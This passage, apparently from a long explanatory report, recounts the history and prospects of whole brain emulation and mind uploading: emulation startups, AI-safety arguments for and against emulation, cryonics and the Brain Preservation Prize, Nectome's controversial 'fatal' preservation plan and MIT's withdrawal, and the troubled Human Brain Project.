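E11 Bio, an FRO in Alameda, California, tries to make the errors easier to catch. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* dates the organization to 2021. Its method, PRISM, makes neurons produce different combinations of proteins, which act like colour-coded labels under the microscope. When the tracing software loses an axon and picks it up again further on, the matching label shows that the two pieces belong together. E11 Bio released the method in October 2025. PRISM depends on expansion microscopy, which Edward Boyden's Synthetic Neurobiology group at MIT introduced in 2015. Freeman works in that group, and Boyden was one of the report's advisers.

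The groups that openly aim to emulate brains are much smaller. Eon Systems, in San Francisco, raised a $3.5 million seed round led by Protocol Labs, according to Untapped Ventures, one of its investors. In March 2026 it announced that it had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that it plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Schons, who wrote a report with one of Eon's shareholders, thinks a convincing mouse emulation will take until the 2030s and cost about 300 times the seed round. Eon could raise more, but its timetable looks like a target set for fundraising. Randal Koene, who took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop, works at the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that relies on donations and combines modelling research with public education about whole brain emulation.

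On 2 November 2026 Stanford University's neuroscience institute announced the newest programme, the Stanford Digital Brain Project. It is described as a "digital twin", but it will be made by training an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, collected over five years. That is about 140 hours a person, a lot by the standards of brain imaging. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the venture capitalist Mark Stevens, Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for the project, and that Stanford would not disclose the amount. One of the two imaging methods, functional MRI, measures blood flow and the other measures magnetic fields outside the head, and neither can pick out single neurons. For that reason Zanichelli and colleagues give non-invasive methods like these only limited coverage.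 The resulting model may predict brain activity very well, but by their definitions it will be a simulation rather than an emulation.

### What an emulation would be for

The simplest reason to emulate a brain is to understand how brains work. In an emulation, unlike in a living mouse, researchers could watch every neuron, silence any one of them, and rerun the same moment with a single change. Schons thinks neither ordinary neuroscience nor AI can offer this combination of a real brain's structure and a computer model's convenience. The benefit depends on the model responding to interference as the animal would, which is a stricter requirement than matching the animal's normal activity. A model fitted only to recordings of undisturbed brains might produce convincing but wrong results in virtual experiments.

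Public statements most often give medicine as the motive. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a May 2026 news article from its communications office, mentions Alzheimer's disease, ALS, addiction and psychiatric illness, and suggests that emulations could screen drugs for safety and effectiveness. It also raises the hope that AI modelled on the brain would use less energy. However, a drug for depression works by changing how cells handle neuromodulators such as serotonin, which the minimal emulation may omit. In Alzheimer's disease and ALS, neurons die, and a model would need to include the chemistry that kills them. Drug testing would therefore need a considerably more detailed emulation than the one the field expects to build first, though basic research could begin with a cruder model.

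AI safety is the most disputed motive, and it brought many people to the subject. In May 2023 the Foresight Institute held a two-day workshop near Oxford, co-chaired by Sandberg. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) argues that software built directly from human brains would share human values from the start, and so might reduce the danger from powerful AI that did not. The organisers thought this could work only if such AI was not about to arrive, if a concerted effort could speed up emulation considerably, and if doing so created no new dangers. About thirty people came, including Hayworth, Hanson, Koene and McIntyre, along with neuroscientists and AI safety researchers. At the end they voted on projects, and the winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

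Marblestone and Payne have a more modest goal, which is to let AI developers look for features worth copying in mammals' reward circuits. Developers train AI systems with reward signals that they design largely by trial and error. Mammals also learn from rewards, but structures deep in their brains issue several competing signals, which on the whole steer them towards bonding, parenting and play. Nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. Marblestone and Payne propose that the US government spend $150 million over five years to map five brains with contrasting social lives: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a territorial tree shrew and a naked mole-rat, which lives in cooperative colonies.

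This plan requires no emulation, which makes it much cheaper and quicker than the workshop's idea. It does rely on wiring to explain reward, which is where wiring is least informative, because dopamine and other reward chemicals spread well beyond the synapse. The plan includes labelling the major transmitters, which helps. But a labelled circuit in a vole is still a long way from a reward signal that makes a language model behave better, and the essay doesn't show how to get from one to the other. Its authors also run or founded the kind of organisation that the plan would fund.

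Some people who worry about AI think brain emulation research could do harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a finished human emulation would be very useful. But it argues that a project is much more likely to get only part of the way, and that its findings about how brains compute would help AI developers build more capable systems sooner. One commenter largely agreed but made an exception for mapping whole brains. The disagreement depends on how much AI developers borrow from neuroscience.

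### Whether it could arrive in time

Schons began with the safety motive but says he is now less sure of it because AI has developed so fast. A 2026 LessWrong memo by the user djbinder, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, makes the case against it in detail. Djbinder starts from Schons's dates and expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Emulation would then come far too late.

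AGI could do the neuroscience, but djbinder thinks it would still need years rather than months because much of the work is physical. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature. Working out how they behave would take three to twelve months, testing the method on a mouse two to four months, and scanning a human brain two to four months. Most of these steps have to wait for the one before. A mistake at the end would be especially serious because the scan destroys the brain, so researchers could not go back to label a molecule they had missed.

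An emulation would also be too expensive to employ as a worker. Djbinder estimates that running one would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, at no more than about five times human speed. That is tens to hundreds of times the price of hiring a person to think, and AI would be far cheaper than the person. Hanson's economy of copied lawyers assumed that copies would be cheap, but at these prices no firm would buy one. Such estimates depend heavily on the level of detail, and compressing the model could lower them, but they would have to fall very far for emulations to compete with AI.

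Djbinder's most useful point for neuroscience is that a model with fixed synapse strengths could form no lasting memories, though it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Most demonstrations, and most estimates of what an emulation would need, hold these strengths fixed. To model lasting memory, researchers need the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. These are hard to observe because microscopes that show synapses in enough detail can image a piece of tissue only once. Getting the rules slightly wrong might produce something like a person on long-term medication, recognisable but with altered moods and habits of learning. Such changes would be acceptable in some research models but disastrous in a copy of someone's mind.

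In the memo, djbinder concludes that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI is probably a poor way to reduce the risks from AI. The main exception is if governments agree to halt AI development long enough for emulations to catch up, which djbinder thinks is unlikely. This is a convincing answer to the 2023 workshop, at least for anyone who shares the memo's timelines. It doesn't weaken the scientific and medical reasons for emulation, since a mouse emulation that arrives in 2040 would still be useful to mouse researchers.

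### Uploading under another name

A sceptic could say that this is mind uploading with the embarrassing part removed. Some of the same people are involved in both. Zanichelli spoke at the 2023 workshop, where he doubted that a wiring map or recordings from brain implants would be enough to reconstruct a human brain faithfully. At least five of the experts thanked in his report were also there, including Sandberg and Hayworth. Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) included talks from E11 Bio and Nectome, the brain-preservation company. The definition of emulation comes from a roadmap whose success criteria included an individual's memories. The 2025 report's scale for grading models has a column for personality, which runs from no traits to a "complete profile". In *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, Eon Systems says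 it wants to "make digital human intelligence a reality".

Brain emulation for research and mind uploading would have different standards of success. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many animals to get enough of it. He calls transferring a whole identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder". A generic mouse would serve every purpose given in the report but would be worthless to someone hoping to outlive their body. People who share a definition also need not share a goal. Many of the 500 may privately hope for uploading, but that doesn't affect whether a fly model is accurate.

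Public enthusiasm makes the distinction hard to maintain. After Janelia released the connectome of a male fly's nervous system in 2026, people posted videos online of virtual flies playing computer games and worried that the flies might be suffering. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, whom the report also thanks, explained that "we have not uploaded flies". In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run the full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration had learned a single track and made little use of the fly's visual input.

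Sceptics have a stronger case on methods. The hardest task in the research programme is working out what neurons do from preserved tissue, and uploading a person would require a more demanding version of the same task. Researchers modelling a generic mouse brain can fill gaps with recordings from other living mice. A brain that has been in storage for decades can't be recorded, and recordings from other people would not supply that person's memories. If the experiments on fish and flies show that structure is enough to work out what neurons do, they will remove one of the main scientific objections to uploading, whatever their purpose. If they show that it isn't, researchers could still build useful models of animals, but reading a particular person's mind from a preserved brain would look much less plausible than it does now.

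## The groups and donors behind uploading, and MIT's break with Nectome

Uploading someone after their death would require a well-preserved brain, and very few neuroscientists have tried to store human brains for that purpose. The people who did try came mostly from futurist clubs and cryonics, and a few rich enthusiasts paid for much of their work. Scientists may have avoided uploading more because of the people involved than because of the idea. Hayworth, who blamed bad philosophy in 2010, was making a version of this argument by 2015. *Nectome*, Harms's April 2026 essay about the brain-preservation startup of that name, quotes him as writing that firms that charge for unproven methods "are effectively making it impossible for mainstream scientists to engage in civil discussion". If he was right, scientists should have been more willing to accept the same ideas and techniques from people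 with better reputations.

### Extropians and cryonicists

The Extropy Institute, whose magazine had published Merkle's and Hanson's essays, also ran conferences and an email list where many later supporters of uploading met. It was small and closed in 2006, when its board announced that its mission was essentially complete. Max More, the magazine's editor, ran the cryonics organisation Alcor from 2011 to 2020, and Merkle has served on Alcor's board. Nick Bostrom, who had posted to the email list as a student, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later the Oxford institute that hosted the 2007 workshop. Extropians still have a mailing list, where Giulio Prisco pasted a *New Scientist* article about Nectome's experiments on pigs in April 2026, in a discussion called *Huge leap for brain preservation* (2026).

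Cryonics was older than the extropians and had more money. It began with *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), in which the physics teacher Robert Ettinger proposed freezing the dead. Biologists could already freeze and revive single cells, and Ettinger thought that doing the same with whole bodies was largely a matter of scale. In Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, Nectome's co-founder Aurelia Song says that Ettinger expected institutions to change quickly and perhaps make freezing the standard way to treat the dying. Sixty years later, the Cryonics Institute (2024) reported 2,255 members, 264 stored people and 269 stored pets. Harms estimates that Alcor has stored about 250 people in 50 years, and that fewer than 50 people a year choose cryonics worldwide. Prices range from $28,000 at the Cryonics Institute to about $200,000 for a whole body at Alcor.

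Most cryonicists hope that future doctors will repair and revive their bodies, which uploading doesn't require. But the two groups shared members and arguments. Hanson and Hayworth both signed Biostasis' *Scientists’ Open Letter on Cryonics*, as did an aerospace engineer, a physicist and several doctors.

Cryobiologists, who study what cold does to living tissue, were determined to keep cryonics out of their field. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology changed its bylaws to let it expel members who froze the dead in the hope of reviving them. This is strong evidence for the bad-company explanation, because members could be expelled for practising cryonics however good their other research was. The California company 21st Century Medicine, which developed the antifreeze Alcor uses, tried for years to distance itself from talk of immortality and concentrate on storing organs for transplant, according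 to Harms.

The cryobiologists also had a scientific complaint, which did not depend on who supported cryonics. Freezing makes ice crystals that tear cells apart, and cryonics companies often reach a client hours or days after death. Harms, an Alcor member, thinks the delay is usually more than a day.

### Oxford, Carboncopies and the 2045 Initiative

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, which gave uploading a base at Oxford. The institute produced the 2008 roadmap and later papers on the ethics and dangers of brain emulation, but it had no laboratory. Its largest donors had other interests. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, committed about £13 million, mainly for work on catastrophic risks such as those from AI. In 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money, and it closed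 in April 2024. In January 2023 Bostrom had apologised for a racist email he sent to the extropian list in the 1990s. The university investigated and accepted that the apology was sincere. The email embarrassed the institute, but it can't explain neuroscientists' views on uploading, which they had formed long before it surfaced.

Randal Koene made a scientific career out of mind uploading. He trained as an electrical engineer in Delft, took a doctorate in computational neuroscience at McGill University and studied memory at Boston University. He usually gets credit for coining the term "whole brain emulation", around 2000. In 2008 he went to Tecnalia, a Spanish research organisation, to run its neuroengineering department, and in 2010 he joined Halcyon Molecular, a Silicon Valley startup backed by the investor Peter Thiel. Halcyon tried to read DNA with electron microscopes and closed in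 2012.

Koene and the physicist Suzanne Gildert founded Carboncopies in 2010. The foundation first described its goal as "substrate-independent minds" rather than the more familiar "mind uploading". It has relied mostly on volunteers and small donations, and it produces workshops, talks and software for testing reconstruction methods. After leaving university research, Koene depended on companies and private donors. This could be because academic funders disliked the idea, or because there was no research programme yet for them to fund.

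Koene was also science director of the 2045 Initiative, the best-publicised and least cautious of these groups. Dmitry Itskov, a Russian who had made a fortune in online media, founded it in 2011. Under his timetable, people would control a robot body by thought by 2020, and surgeons would be able to move a living brain into one by 2025. An artificial brain holding a person's personality would follow by 2035, and a body made of light by 2045. Itskov paid for much of the work himself, and in 2012 he wrote to the billionaires on the *Forbes* list to ask for more money. The following June he held a congress in New York, where the speakers included Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the geneticist George Church, Koene, Hayworth and several religious leaders. The first two deadlines have passed unmet, and the initiative has done little in public since the mid-2010s.

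A sceptical neuroscientist could easily have learned about uploading from Itskov's congress and dismissed it. But eminent scientists spoke there, which they probably wouldn't have done if it would ruin their reputations. The roadmap is a better test of whether scientists objected to uploading itself or to its promoters, because it came from Oxford, did not promise immortality and listed its own untested assumptions. Seven years later, Hendricks and Miller still made the same scientific objection, that a wiring diagram leaves out too much.

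### A prize for preserving a brain

Hayworth was a young neuroscientist in Boston when he set up the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2009. He did not believe cryonics companies preserved the wiring of the brain, and in 2010 the foundation offered a prize to anyone who could show that their method preserved it. He later said he meant the prize as a challenge to Alcor and similar companies to "put up or shut up". Saar Wilf, a technology entrepreneur, provided $100,000, anonymously at first.

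According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Prize Overview*, a winning method had to keep every neuron and synapse in a whole brain intact and traceable under an electron microscope, in a state that would last more than 100 years. A quarter of the prize money was for preserving a small brain, such as a mouse's, and the rest was for a large one, such as a pig's. For the large brain, the surgery also had to be suitable in principle for a hospital patient and potentially cost under $20,000. The foundation acknowledged that nobody knew exactly which molecules memory depends on, and said it would set further prizes if preserving the wiring turned out not to be enough.

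Two teams competed seriously. Shawn Mikula, who worked in Winfried Denk's laboratory at the Max Planck Society, one of the leading centres of connectomics, embedded mouse brains in plastic. Greg Fahy at 21st Century Medicine used low temperatures. Mikula's entry is evidence against the bad-company explanation, since a researcher in a mainstream laboratory was willing to compete for a prize meant to advance uploading. His method was also useful for mapping a mouse brain, which was his main interest.

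The winning idea combined the two approaches. It came from Aurelia Song, a computer scientist with no training in biology, whom the press and this history's earlier sources call Robert McIntyre. As a student at MIT, she had built the foundation's website and raised money for it. She persuaded Fahy's company to hire her. Popular Science's *Researchers Have Preserved An Entire Rabbit Brain* reports that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed much the same method in 1986 and that Fahy had tried it on kidneys.

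Song's problem was that antifreeze damages the brain it is meant to protect. Cryonics companies pump cryoprotectant, a strong antifreeze, through the blood vessels to prevent ice. Cryoprotectant crosses from the blood into the brain slowly, so it draws water out of the cells faster than it can replace it. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine’s Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* describes brains that shrank to half their size, with the nerve fibres so squashed together that nobody could trace them. Song's method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, fixes the tissue in place before the antifreeze goes in:

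1. The surgeon anaesthetises the animal and pumps glutaraldehyde through the arteries that supply its brain. Glutaraldehyde is a fixative that microscopists already use, and it ties neighbouring proteins together with chemical bonds. Almost all decay stops within minutes, and the animal dies.
2. The fixative continues to flow for about an hour, after which the brain can sit at room temperature for days without much change.
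3. The team adds cryoprotectant gradually, along with a chemical that helps it through the blood–brain barrier, the lining that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. Because the tissue is no longer decaying, there is time to do this slowly enough to avoid shrinkage.
4. A freezer cools the brain to −135°C. The liquid inside hardens into a glass, with no ice crystals.

The first step forms permanent bonds, so the brain can never work again. Someone hoping for biological revival would gain little from the method, and Hayworth has called it "cryonics for uploaders". *Cryobiology*, the journal of the society that had barred cryonicists, published the method in 2015.

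### What the microscope showed

On 25 September 2015 Hayworth and Michael Shermer, a well-known professional sceptic who advised the foundation, watched Song preserve a live rabbit's brain. Both saw it go into the freezer, and Hayworth saw it come out the next day as a solid block. He supervised the slicing and spent four months examining the tissue. He had also found damage in the core of Mikula's mouse brain, which disqualified it. In February 2016 Song's team won $26,735, a quarter of a prize fund that had grown to $106,940. The remaining $80,000 was awarded for the pig brain in March 2018.

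According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize*, Hayworth took ordinary electron microscope images of hundreds of places in the rabbit brain, which show intact membranes and synapses that look like those in freshly fixed tissue. He also made three-dimensional images of three small blocks, two from the cortex and one from the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, by shaving the surface with an ion beam and photographing each new face. For the pig, he imaged blocks from randomly chosen regions, with details as small as 8 nanometres. A typical synapse is about 100 nanometres wide. Hayworth and the Princeton neuroscientist Sebastian Seung traced nerve fibres through the images and agreed that the connections were traceable. The foundation put the images and data online so that anyone could check them.

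The judges examined samples of the pig brain and inferred that the rest was intact, though Live Science later reported that every neural link was intact and visible. The inference is reasonable if the samples were random, but it could miss a small region that the fixative never reached. The rabbit brain had spent only one night in the freezer, so the claim that it would last a century is a prediction from physics. That prediction is fairly safe, because molecules in a glassy solid can barely move.

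The images also could not show whether the animals' memories were still there. Glutaraldehyde holds most proteins roughly in place, and other researchers have used fluorescent labels to find many kinds of protein in tissue fixed this way. That may answer Hendricks's worry about receptors that move without changing a synapse's shape. But the judges looked at shapes, and nobody tested whether trained and untrained animals look different after the procedure. The animals were also healthy, and their blood was flowing until the fixative arrived, which is not usually the case when people die.

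In *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, the Brain Preservation Foundation states that it did not support offering the method to patients, since a single laboratory success is little evidence of quality control. After the rabbit prize, people asked Hayworth whether cryonics companies should start using the method, and in the foundation's *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics* he answered with a "steadfast NO". However, Hayworth (2018), in *Letter of support for Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreservation*, wrote in January of that year that doctors should eventually be able to offer it to terminally ill patients as a form of assisted suicide.

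### A "100 percent fatal" service

Song did not wait for that debate to finish. She and Michael McCanna, another MIT graduate, had founded Nectome to use the method on people. In early 2018 it joined Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Airbnb and Dropbox. On 13 March, the day the foundation announced the pig prize, MIT's magazine, MIT Technology Review, published an article about the company titled *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”*.

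The founders planned to connect terminally ill people to a heart-lung machine, put them under general anaesthetic and pump in the embalming chemicals while they were still alive. They had consulted lawyers and believed that California's law on assisted dying would allow it. Song called the procedure "100 percent fatal" and gave that as the reason Nectome had no rivals at Y Combinator. The company's website carried the line "What if we told you we could back up your mind?"

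The service was not yet for sale, but people could join a waiting list with a fully refundable $10,000 deposit. Twenty-five people had joined, including Sam Altman, then the president of Y Combinator, who told the magazine that he assumed his brain would be uploaded. Korosec (2018) reported in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* that the deposits totaled more than $200,000. Nectome had also raised about $1 million from investors.

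In February the team had already tried the procedure on a human body. They waited several weeks in a rented flat in Portland, Oregon, for a body-donation company to supply one, and began work on an elderly woman's brain two and a half hours after her death. Song called the brain "one of the best-preserved ever", though she said the delay had damaged it.

Nectome had also received a federal grant from the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), part of the NIH. It was worth more than $915,000 according to Quartz's *MIT will terminate its contract with Nectome*, or $960,000 according to MIT Technology Review. About $300,000 of it was for Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT, which was trying to combine Nectome's chemistry with expansion microscopy. The grant application had mentioned a "commercial opportunity in offering brain preservation", for purposes that included drug research. So the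 government knew the company hoped to sell preservation when it funded the chemistry, although a tool for drug research is very different from a service for the dying.

Hayworth thought mind uploading would happen and said he would probably choose the procedure himself if he were dying. But he wanted the protocol published in a medical journal before anyone sold it, and he thought that Song, by taking deposits, "may have already crossed" a very fine line. He said the company could look as though it was enticing people to commit suicide. Hendricks was harsher, calling it "comically arrogant" to burden future generations with banks of brains and comparing the customers to "cartoon bad guys". Boyden said that storing the information in a brain might be very useful if companies were honest about what nobody knows.

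### Why MIT ended the contract

On 2 April, less than three weeks after the article, the MIT Media Lab announced that MIT would end its part of the grant. The lab cited the "scientific premises underlying the company's commercial plans" and "certain public statements that the company has made". It explained the scientific reasons at some length but never identified the statements.

The scientific explanation was that nobody knows which molecules a method must preserve to keep memories, so nobody can say whether any method preserves enough. Nor can anyone measure consciousness, so nobody could tell whether a simulated brain was conscious. Some critics went further than saying the answers were unknown. The Karolinska Institute neuroscientist Sten Linnarsson called Nectome's basic proposition "just false" and "something that just can't happen", in a passage reprinted in the Genetic Literacy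 Project's *MIT Media Lab halts relationship with startup Nectome* (2018). In Live Science's *MIT Just Cut Ties with Nectome, the '100-Percent-Fatal' Brain-Preserving Company*, the Harvard neuroscientist Sam Gershman said that "almost certainly" nobody could reconstruct all of a person's memories from connections alone. Jens Foell of Florida State University pointed out that some of the proteins that control a cell's firing are short-lived.

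Seung, who had judged the pig brain, defended the company in public, almost alone among neuroscientists. He agreed that its route to revival was "far-fetched". But he thought a dying person could rationally prefer it to an ordinary death, with no chance of revival, or to Alcor, which had not shown that it preserved the connectome. His view doesn't contradict MIT's, because a dying person can accept that nobody knows whether the method works and still prefer a small chance to none.

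Linnarsson's other objection was ethical and concerned that proviso. He said that by lending the company credibility, MIT had raised the chance that "some people actually kill themselves to donate their brains". Anyone who trusted the promise might end their life earlier than they otherwise would. MIT's announcement does not mention suicide, patients or the waiting list. Its managers may have cared about them and preferred not to say so, but the reasons they gave were scientific. Only the reference to public statements suggests that they were also thinking of MIT's reputation.

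Concern for its reputation best explains why MIT broke with Nectome when it did. The gaps in knowledge that MIT described were just as wide when Boyden's laboratory joined the grant, and the laboratory's work didn't depend on closing them. MIT praised that work, saying it could help with drug discovery, brain mapping and brain banks. It ended research it considered valuable because Nectome was also selling something MIT could not defend. The episode is good evidence that uploading's association with groups like Nectome did it some harm. But Nectome was a liability largely because it had promised more than the science could support, so MIT's reaction wasn't just prejudice against transhumanists.

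Song replied the next day in an email to Live Science that Nectome had no plans to use embalming fluid "on a living animal or human", and that it would be irresponsible to rush to apply the method. The March article had described a plan to use it on living patients, and the rabbit she had preserved at her previous company was alive when the fluid went in. She also denied expecting to rebuild a mind from the connectome alone, which she called a "vital first step". Nectome removed the promise to back up minds from its website. The BBC's *Brain back-up firm Nectome loses link to MIT* quotes the replacement text, which promised to develop brain preservation only "in the light", with advice from medical and neuroscience experts. Song said that the rest of the NIMH grant was "in transition" and that she hoped MIT would work with the company again.

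Live Science thought the original article had flattered Nectome. Harms, who hopes the company succeeds, remembers the article as the start of a media firestorm and blames Nectome for much of it, because the company talked about death and uploads rather than about preserving people who were already dying. Both accounts are fair, since the article took the technology seriously but most readers probably remembered the headline.

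### What Nectome learned from dead brains

Nectome survived on about $2 million from investors and grants. McCanna left, and during the pandemic Song ran the company alone from Oregon. She gave up on embalming living people, because the law in Oregon and elsewhere lets terminally ill patients swallow a lethal prescription but doesn't let anyone connect them to a pump until a doctor or nurse has pronounced them dead.

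Song had planned to work with hospices, expecting to have about two hours after death to preserve a brain, but her experiments showed that she had less time. Song (2026), in *What’s the distinction between a pre-mortem process*, describes her best-preserved human brain so far, from a 46-year-old man who died of ALS and donated his body. She reached him 90 minutes after his death. Parts of the brain received no fluid, and when Hayworth looked at images from a good part, he judged that nobody could trace the connections. By that standard, the Portland brain of 2018 was almost certainly a failure, since it was preserved after an hour's more delay.

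When blood stops flowing, the cells lining the smallest vessels swell and block them, so the fixative can't get through. A preprint on pigs that Nectome published in March 2026 puts the limit for starting preservation at about 14 minutes. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026) reports that brains preserved sooner looked clean, and that at 18 minutes the cells were breaking down. Song works to a 12-minute limit and can now complete the surgery on a pig in under five. The preserved bodies go into a freezer at −32°C, much warmer than before, because the cryoprotectant prevents ice at that temperature. Images show intact membranes and synapses, and the team could trace fibres through them, but Future Timeline (2026) notes that the study recovered no activity or memory.

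This is an advance on 2018 because nobody has to be embalmed alive. But the pigs were young and healthy, and according to Harms they did not die from the drugs that patients take. A sick person who swallows those drugs may take most of an hour to die, sometimes much longer, and circulation may start to fail well before death. Harms gives a 45% chance that full preservation will be impossible in at least a quarter of cases, and expects Nectome to lose large parts of many early clients' brains.

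Linnarsson's ethical objection still applies in a different form. The procedure no longer kills the patient, but only people who choose an assisted death can get it. Harms estimates that about three-quarters of Americans could qualify if they were willing to "shop around for pessimistic doctors". That remark helps show why critics think a sales pitch for preservation could distort a decision about dying. Hayworth's sequence of publication and medical debate before sales would at least expose the problem before customers had paid.

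Nectome has started selling preservation anyway. In *Less Dead* (2026), Song offers it "for the purpose of future revival" and says the company takes no position on whether that would be by uploading. The price is $250,000, with early discounts to $100,000. Buyers could also get a $20,000 card that takes a little more off the price each year until the procedure is free, and Harms bought two of these. As of April 2026, Nectome had preserved no paying human client, and its first commercial sale was for preserving a pet dog. Harms guesses that the company was spending at least $1 million a year and had about $750,000 in the bank at the start of 2026. A group of investors from Chicago had recently withdrawn without giving a reason.

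A cheaper Oregon company, Sparks Brain Preservation, says it has preserved 21 people and 11 pets, for $36,000 to $59,000 each. It accepts people who died days earlier and soaks the brain in fixative when the vessels are too badly blocked. It admits that it does not yet know how to preserve the wiring of a whole human brain reliably. Soaking is also slow. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* found that cryoprotectant takes about ten months to spread evenly through a human brain, and that brains frozen too soon showed signs of ice. Conventional cryonics may also improve. A 2026 preprint from Fahy and colleagues reports that the brain shrinkage is partly reversible, but *Honey I shrunk the brain*, a critique of the preprint, notes that the human evidence comes from one man's brain and that Fahy's group has not published some key results.

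### The company in 2026

The money still comes from a small circle. Nectome's largest recent investment, $550,000, was recommended by Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, largely to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Critch put the method to a proper test before recommending the investment. He watched Song preserve a rat five minutes after its heart had stopped. She kept half the brain at −32°C overnight and the other half in an oven at 60°C, to imitate a week or more at room temperature. Critch picked slices with a random number generator and had neuroscientists examine them at a microscopy laboratory at Berkeley. Both halves were traceable. The test used only one rat, but few startups let an investor choose the samples. The same fund supports the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety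 organisation where Harms works.

The judges belong to the same circle. Song co-founded and advises Eon Systems, which wants to emulate a mouse. Hayworth took images for her 2026 preprint, and she has asked him to be heavily involved in certifying Nectome. In *Setting standards for brain preservation quality*, his Brain Preservation Foundation announced a plan to accredit providers, because until now nobody independent has checked them. Hayworth's record suggests that he would be strict. He disqualified a rival entry over damage that others might have excused, turned down the cryonics companies, and publicly objected when Eon overstated the significance of its simulated fly. But outsiders will be hard to persuade, however honest he is, if the same man designs the test, takes the images and grades the result. The foundation has modest public support, with 950 signatures on its petition for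 access to brain preservation by December 2024.

MIT Technology Review returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a survey of "mind savers" that covers freezing brains, uploading memories, head transplants and "mindclones", software avatars that their advocates hope will one day be conscious. It discusses how feasible each idea is and what useful research might come of it even if nobody lives forever. The survey is more sympathetic than most of the coverage in 2018, but it still groups uploading with the work of Sergio Canavero, the Italian surgeon whose plans for head transplants, one spinal specialist told the magazine, deserve "zero attention".

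MIT is now comfortable discussing the idea. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, six researchers at the MIT brain institute give their views on whole brain emulation, which the introduction describes as a matter of "serious academic debate". MIT seems to accept discussing an unproven technology but not selling it, roughly the distinction Hendricks made in 2015.

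## What publicly funded brain simulation did for the idea

The groups that promoted uploading had little money. Two government-backed projects come close to testing whether a proper budget would have brought the idea into mainstream neuroscience. Switzerland paid for the Blue Brain Project from 2005 to 2024, and the European Union was the main funder of the Human Brain Project from 2013 to 2023. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded both and wanted them to lead to a detailed computer model of the human brain.

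Fringe ideas have trouble attracting grants. Popular Science's *The Neuroscientist Who Wants To Upload Humanity To A Computer*, a 2014 profile of Randal Koene, quotes Joe Strout, who ran an online discussion group on uploading in the 1990s. Strout said that senior neuroscientists would talk about uploading over a beer, but that it was "too fringe for people who were trying to get grants". Markram could ask for money more easily because he was a respected experimenter and was offering a general model of the human brain, for use in medicine and computing. His private hopes were closer to the uploaders' than this project was. His son is autistic, and in 2013 he told *The Guardian* that he wanted to step inside a simulation of his son's brain.

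### Markram's ten years

Markram was cautious at first. Boston University's *Mind over matter* reports him saying in 2006 that an accurate software replica of the human brain "may not be completed in our lifetime". On 22 July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford, "We can do it within 10 years", and promised that a hologram would come to TED to talk about it if he succeeded. He also suggested that the model might be conscious. Blue Brain did not publish a comprehensive account of its results until 2015.

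He was less tolerant of other people's claims. In November 2009 the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced a program that simulated a cat's brain. Markram challenged this in an open letter to IBM's chief technical officer, according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*

The European Commission was then planning a competition for "flagship" projects worth about €1 billion each, which it hoped would help European industry catch up with the United States. *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, Stefan Theil's article in Scientific American, reports that a secret jury of 25 experts, at least one of them a neuroscientist, chose the Human Brain Project and a graphene project from six finalists. Christoph Ebell, who later became the Human Brain Project's executive director, said that Markram "told them exactly what they wanted to hear". Ebell also described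 a feedback loop in which officials asked for more exciting proposals, scientists promised more, and everyone began repeating the promises.

When the Human Brain Project started in 2013, Markram repeated the claim from his 2009 TED talk that the human brain could be reconstructed and simulated, cell by cell, within a decade. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) said of his first attempt, "He did not succeed." The second deadline passed in 2023, also without a simulated human brain.

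### The open letter

The project was in trouble within a year. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut a subproject on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, and 18 laboratories lost their place. On 7 July more than 150 neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which over 800 people eventually signed.

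The signatories wrote that many laboratories had refused to join from the start because the approach was too narrow, and that the latest plan narrowed it further. They also criticised the quality of the project's governance and its lack of openness, and called for a transparent review. If the Commission could not provide one, they wanted it to give the money to individual researchers, about €50 million a year from the Commission and another €50 million mostly from member states. If it did neither, they would not apply for the partnering grants that the project depended on.

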